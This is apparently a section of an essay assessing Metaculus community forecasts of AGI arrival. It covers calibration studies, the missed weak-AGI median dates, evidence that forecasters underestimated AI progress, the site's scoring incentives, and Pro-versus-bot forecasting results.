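Forecasts without fixed criteria are hard to check. Science And Sciencibility's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) summarizes an argument by four scholars that AGI has already arrived, if the term means convincingly imitating a person's broad and flexible abilities. New Savanna's *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026) presents a reply by Gary Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, who argue that good benchmark scores don't show an ability to handle novelty. The two sides can disagree about whether the same model is AGI because they disagree about what general intelligence is.

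A written list of conditions makes it harder to change the definition of AGI later. Nobody can claim that AGI has arrived just because a new model seems clever, or add a fifth condition once a system has met the first four. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* argues that companies mislead students choosing what to study and executives deciding where to invest when they set a low bar for AGI and then claim to be close to it. A public list protects against this only if people who quote the date also explain the conditions.

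However, fixed criteria can become outdated. In 2020, a video game must have seemed a reasonable test of whether an AI could learn something new. By late 2026, AI systems were proving famous mathematical conjectures, but the same game could still delay the weak AGI date. Rewriting the list would make it more relevant but would also make the new forecasts hard to compare with the old ones.

The general AI date is still useful alongside other forecasts, such as those about jobs or the length of tasks that AI can complete. A careful writer could say that Metaculus forecasters give even odds that a single AI system will, by April 2030, be able to pass for human in a two-hour conversation, build a complicated model car and do well on set tests of knowledge and coding.

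## How accurate the community has been on AI

Both AGI questions are still open, so evidence about accuracy has to come from other AI questions, mostly about smaller and nearer events. Two studies looked at Metaculus's AI questions, but both are several years old.

### Two early studies

An independent reviewer gathered all 259 AI questions then on Metaculus and took the community prediction for each a quarter of the way through the question's life, before the answer became obvious.

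Of the resolved questions, 41 asked whether a development would happen by a given date, usually within a few months. The community's probabilities implied that about 17 of these developments would happen, and 11 did. If the outcomes were independent and the probabilities accurate, 11 or fewer would happen only about 2.5% of the time. But a slow period in AI can delay several developments at once, so this is weak evidence that the community's probabilities were too high.

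The numerical questions give clearer evidence of overconfidence. If forecasters judge their own uncertainty well, the answer should fall inside the middle-half range about half the time. It did so on only 2 of 16 questions, which would happen by luck about once in 480 tries if the questions were independent. Eight answers showed faster or riskier progress than forecast, and eight showed slower or safer progress. The two successes were about how many papers researchers would publish on a topic in a year, which can be forecast fairly well by extending the trend. On other questions, bitcoin miners pushed up the price of graphics chips, or a benchmark score stalled, apparently because nobody had tried to beat it.

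Forecasts of when something will happen are harder to judge. Six of the seven such questions that had resolved did so earlier than forecast, but events that happen early are always the first to resolve, so they are overrepresented in this sample. The reviewer therefore also compared the number of resolutions with the number the forecasts implied. Eleven questions had been given at least a 25% chance of resolving by the time of the review, and their forecasts together implied at least 5.75 resolutions. Four had resolved, and one more arguably should have been counted. The record was also incomplete because some overdue questions had not been settled. The person who wrote many of the unresolved questions promised to settle up to 40 overdue ones, but had not done so eighteen months later.

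Metaculus later ran its own analysis, partly to answer a claim that its AI forecasts were "near chance". It covered 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 questions about a number or date.

| | Yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | Numbers and dates (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction, since retired | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Forecast with no knowledge | 0.25 | 0.172 |

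The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to forecasts of quantities. It treats each forecast as a set of yes-or-no forecasts ("will the answer be below x?"), one for every possible x, and averages their Brier scores. Lower scores are again better.

Always answering 50% earns a Brier score of 0.25, and random probabilities earn 0.33 on average, so the community's 0.207 is a little better than chance. But even a good forecaster can score badly on hard questions. Someone who correctly gives an event a probability p can expect a score of p(1 − p), which is 0.21 when p is 70%. When Metaculus simulated outcomes assuming the community's probabilities were exactly right, the community still scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The score is therefore not good evidence that the community was guessing, but 64 questions are too few to establish that its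 probabilities were right.

The result for numbers and dates looks more impressive, with an error 44% below the baseline. But the baseline spreads its probability evenly over the range the question's author chose, so a needlessly wide range makes it easy to beat. The community could also have achieved this result while being overconfident, as it was in the earlier review. Replying to a reader's comment, a Metaculus author acknowledged that the community had been overconfident on its worst-scoring numeric and date questions, a fault that the CRPS penalizes only mildly.

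Metaculus suspects that AI questions are harder than most. The community's Brier score for all questions that resolved in 2021 was 0.108, about half its score on AI, although the two figures may not cover the same part of the time each question was open. Weighting forecasters by their record also helped more on AI, lowering the Brier score on yes-or-no questions from 0.207 to 0.182. The weighting gave no such benefit on questions about numbers and dates, so Metaculus probably did little harm to the AGI forecasts by retiring it.

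### The missed date for weak AGI

In 2023, The Decoder reported that the community expected weak AGI in January 2026. At the time, 747 people had forecast on the question, which was still open when January 2026 passed. A copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) from late 2024 had a median of 14 October 2026, and that date has also passed.

Even good forecasters should miss about half of their median dates, and two misses on the same question are not independent. The middle 50% of the late-2024 forecast extended to May 2029, so that forecast could still turn out to be reasonable.

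Although the 2023 forecast missed, it holds up fairly well on the broad question of how capable AI would be by early 2026. In February 2026, Ethan Mollick counted the Atari game as the only condition left, though his claim about the Turing test is doubtful. General-purpose models couldn't play the game in 2025, so the gap in ability was real, but no lab had much commercial reason to close it. The same was true of the stalled benchmarks in the early review.

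But anyone could have read the criteria. On *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a related question on a play-money betting site, one user bet against, citing the Atari game and the rule that a single system must do everything. One bettor isn't much evidence, but it does show that the obstacle was foreseeable. The forecasters were asked when a list of conditions would be met, and they seem to have underrated the awkward items on the list. So the miss counts against them as forecasters of the question more than as judges of AI. (It may not even be final, because a panel could still rule that some earlier system qualified.)

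### Evidence that forecasters expected too little

More recent evidence suggests the opposite, though none of it comes from the Metaculus crowd. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, mainly from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers.

The researchers' median date for AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025 and was more bullish than most of its members, forecast a score of 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026. The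 best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Todd's explanation is that AI progress had sped up in 2024 and nobody knew whether that would last. Many of Todd's own forecasts landed halfway between the old trend and the faster new one, and the faster one continued. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, where most correctly expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment yet.

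Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported a milder result from a survey about 2025. Most of the 421 respondents came through the social media posts and newsletter of AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments. Most had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

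| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

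The survey's respondents were close on most of the benchmarks, but their forecasts were too low for Cybench and too high for public concern. They underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that the growth rates they used would have led to a large underestimate even with the correct one.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third in that survey but still underestimated AI progress the following year. Her January forecast of the length of software tasks that AI could complete already looked clearly too conservative by early March (Cotra 2026, *Hurtling through 2026*).

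The Metaculus crowd may have made the same mistake. Its AGI dates moved later during 2025, which fits that guess, but no one has yet scored its recent questions in the same way. The early studies don't contradict the guess, because they cover a different period, when betting on delay was often right.

### From short questions to AGI

Even if the community proved excellent at forecasting next year's benchmark scores, that might not tell us much about how well it forecasts AGI. In Epoch AI's survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected them later. Two people can agree about next year's scores and disagree by decades about AGI because they disagree about how much the benchmarks measure, which a year of results can't settle.

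Nardo (2026) worries in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that some forecasters who built good records by extending trends in AI capabilities have worse records on politics, economics and culture, which increasingly determine how AI will go. This is a bigger problem for Metaculus's questions on laws and employment than for the AGI dates, which are mostly about capabilities. The AGI dates still depend on funding, regulation and whether anyone chooses to build the robot.

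The site's rewards don't help much either. Metaculus defines a spot score as one that counts only the forecast standing at one moment, normally when the site first reveals the community prediction. For the general AI question, it lists August 2020 as the spot-scoring date and 2199 as the closing date. Nobody received a score in August 2020, since the question hadn't resolved, but an eventual spot score won't count any forecast entered after that date.

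The ordinary score averages over the whole time the question is scheduled to be open, about 179 years. If AGI arrives early, the remaining time counts as zero. A forecast made in December 2026 and proved right in April 2030 would have stood for about 3.4 years, or 1.9% of the total. The best possible Baseline score on a date question is +183, so even a perfect forecast would earn between three and four points. By comparison, an 80% forecast on an ordinary yes-or-no question earns 68 points if the event happens and the forecast stood the whole time the question was open.

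Medals are no better, because a question that closes early stays in the period to which Metaculus first assigned it, according to the site's *Medals FAQ*. Any accuracy medal that depends on the general AI question would therefore have to wait until at least the end of 2199.

Metaculus has a good reason for these rules. Suppose ten questions each run for five years, with an even chance of resolving Yes this week and otherwise resolving No at the end. If the site rewarded results as they came in, someone who had said 99% on all ten would look very accurate for five years, because only the Yes results would be in. Similarly, people who expect AGI soon could collect their points decades before the skeptics could. Scoring the time left after an early resolution as zero prevents this, and an honest forecast still has the best expected score. But the rule also gives forecasters almost no reason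 to work on an AGI question when they could work on one about next month's election.

Points aren't the only motive. Many people forecast AGI because they care about the answer, and they can practice on shorter-term AI questions that do resolve. Both encourage effort, but forecasters still can't learn from their errors about when AGI arrives, because it hasn't arrived yet.

Caring about the answer also affects who chooses to forecast. Metaculus defends crowd forecasts by arguing that individual errors tend to cancel out, "provided the whole group is not biased in the same way". A self-selected group interested in the dangers of AI may well share a bias, perhaps toward early dates. Such groups don't always expect too much, though. The AI Digest respondents, who were also self-selected and at least as worried, underestimated revenue by half.

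Old forecasts are a more mechanical problem. The general AI question can keep an untouched forecast for about 18 years. The site gives recent forecasts more weight, and *The State of Metaculus* explains that users can also withdraw forecasts they no longer want to maintain. Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* describes a tool for finding and renewing one's oldest forecasts. Both tools depend on people visiting the site, so only the weighting reduces the influence of forecasts from those who have left. It does so substantially when many others are updating.

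It is harder to correct for forecasters being able to see the community prediction. Metaculus staff concede that a user who always copied it would get a high Baseline score, because it is generally a good forecast. To address this, Metaculus hides the prediction for a period after a question opens, and some tournaments give extra credit for forecasts made during that period. On the general AI question, the spot-scoring date suggests that the hidden period ended in August 2020.

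Copying a good forecast is sensible for an individual forecaster, but it adds no information, and on a question with no feedback an early mistake could last. The community's AGI date has moved by years in both directions since 2025, so copying clearly doesn't stop the forecast from changing, though it may slow the changes.

### Professionals, bots and the alternative to a crowd

Metaculus also compares its Pro Forecasters with AI systems, or bots. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten Pros beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. On a yes-or-no question, that is about the gain from assigning the right answer a probability of 70.2% rather than 70%.

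| Season | Pros' lead over the bot team, points per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | 20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The summer gap has a p-value of 0.935, meaning that if the teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93.5% of the time. This doesn't prove that they are equal. Metaculus's 95% confidence interval for the spring result runs from a Pro lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37. Four of the ten Pros individually beat every bot in the summer. Choosing the bots carefully also mattered, since a team of all 274 lost to the Pros by about 12 points.

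Bots have also done well against a wider field. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in late August they held five of the top ten places in the Summer Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that builds such bots. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment is more skeptical about ForecastBench, a separate test on which AI has reportedly drawn level with superforecasters. It objects that some of the questions are about sports or climate records and that the top systems may partly be repackaging market prices. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has an interest here too.

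In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) argues that AI forecasters are now better than Metaculus or prediction markets. He complains that those sites cover only a small sample of general-interest questions and that their resolution criteria repeatedly cause confusion. An AI forecaster, he says, will answer any question, including what would happen if a particular policy passed. He admits that this ability needs more testing. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

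He is probably right about convenience, and a planner who needs a forecast on an obscure chip regulation might do better with a good bot than with nine Metaculus users. The case for bots is weaker for AGI dates. Metaculus scored the spring contest on 297 questions that resolved between January and May 2026, so the bots have shown their skill only over weeks and months. Nobody has tested them on questions that take a decade to resolve. A bot that searches the web for evidence on AGI will also find the community prediction, and may anchor on it as people do.

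Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where methods that work elsewhere seem to fail, though he notes that some experts disagree. He reports that early in the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI published its AI's solution to one in September.
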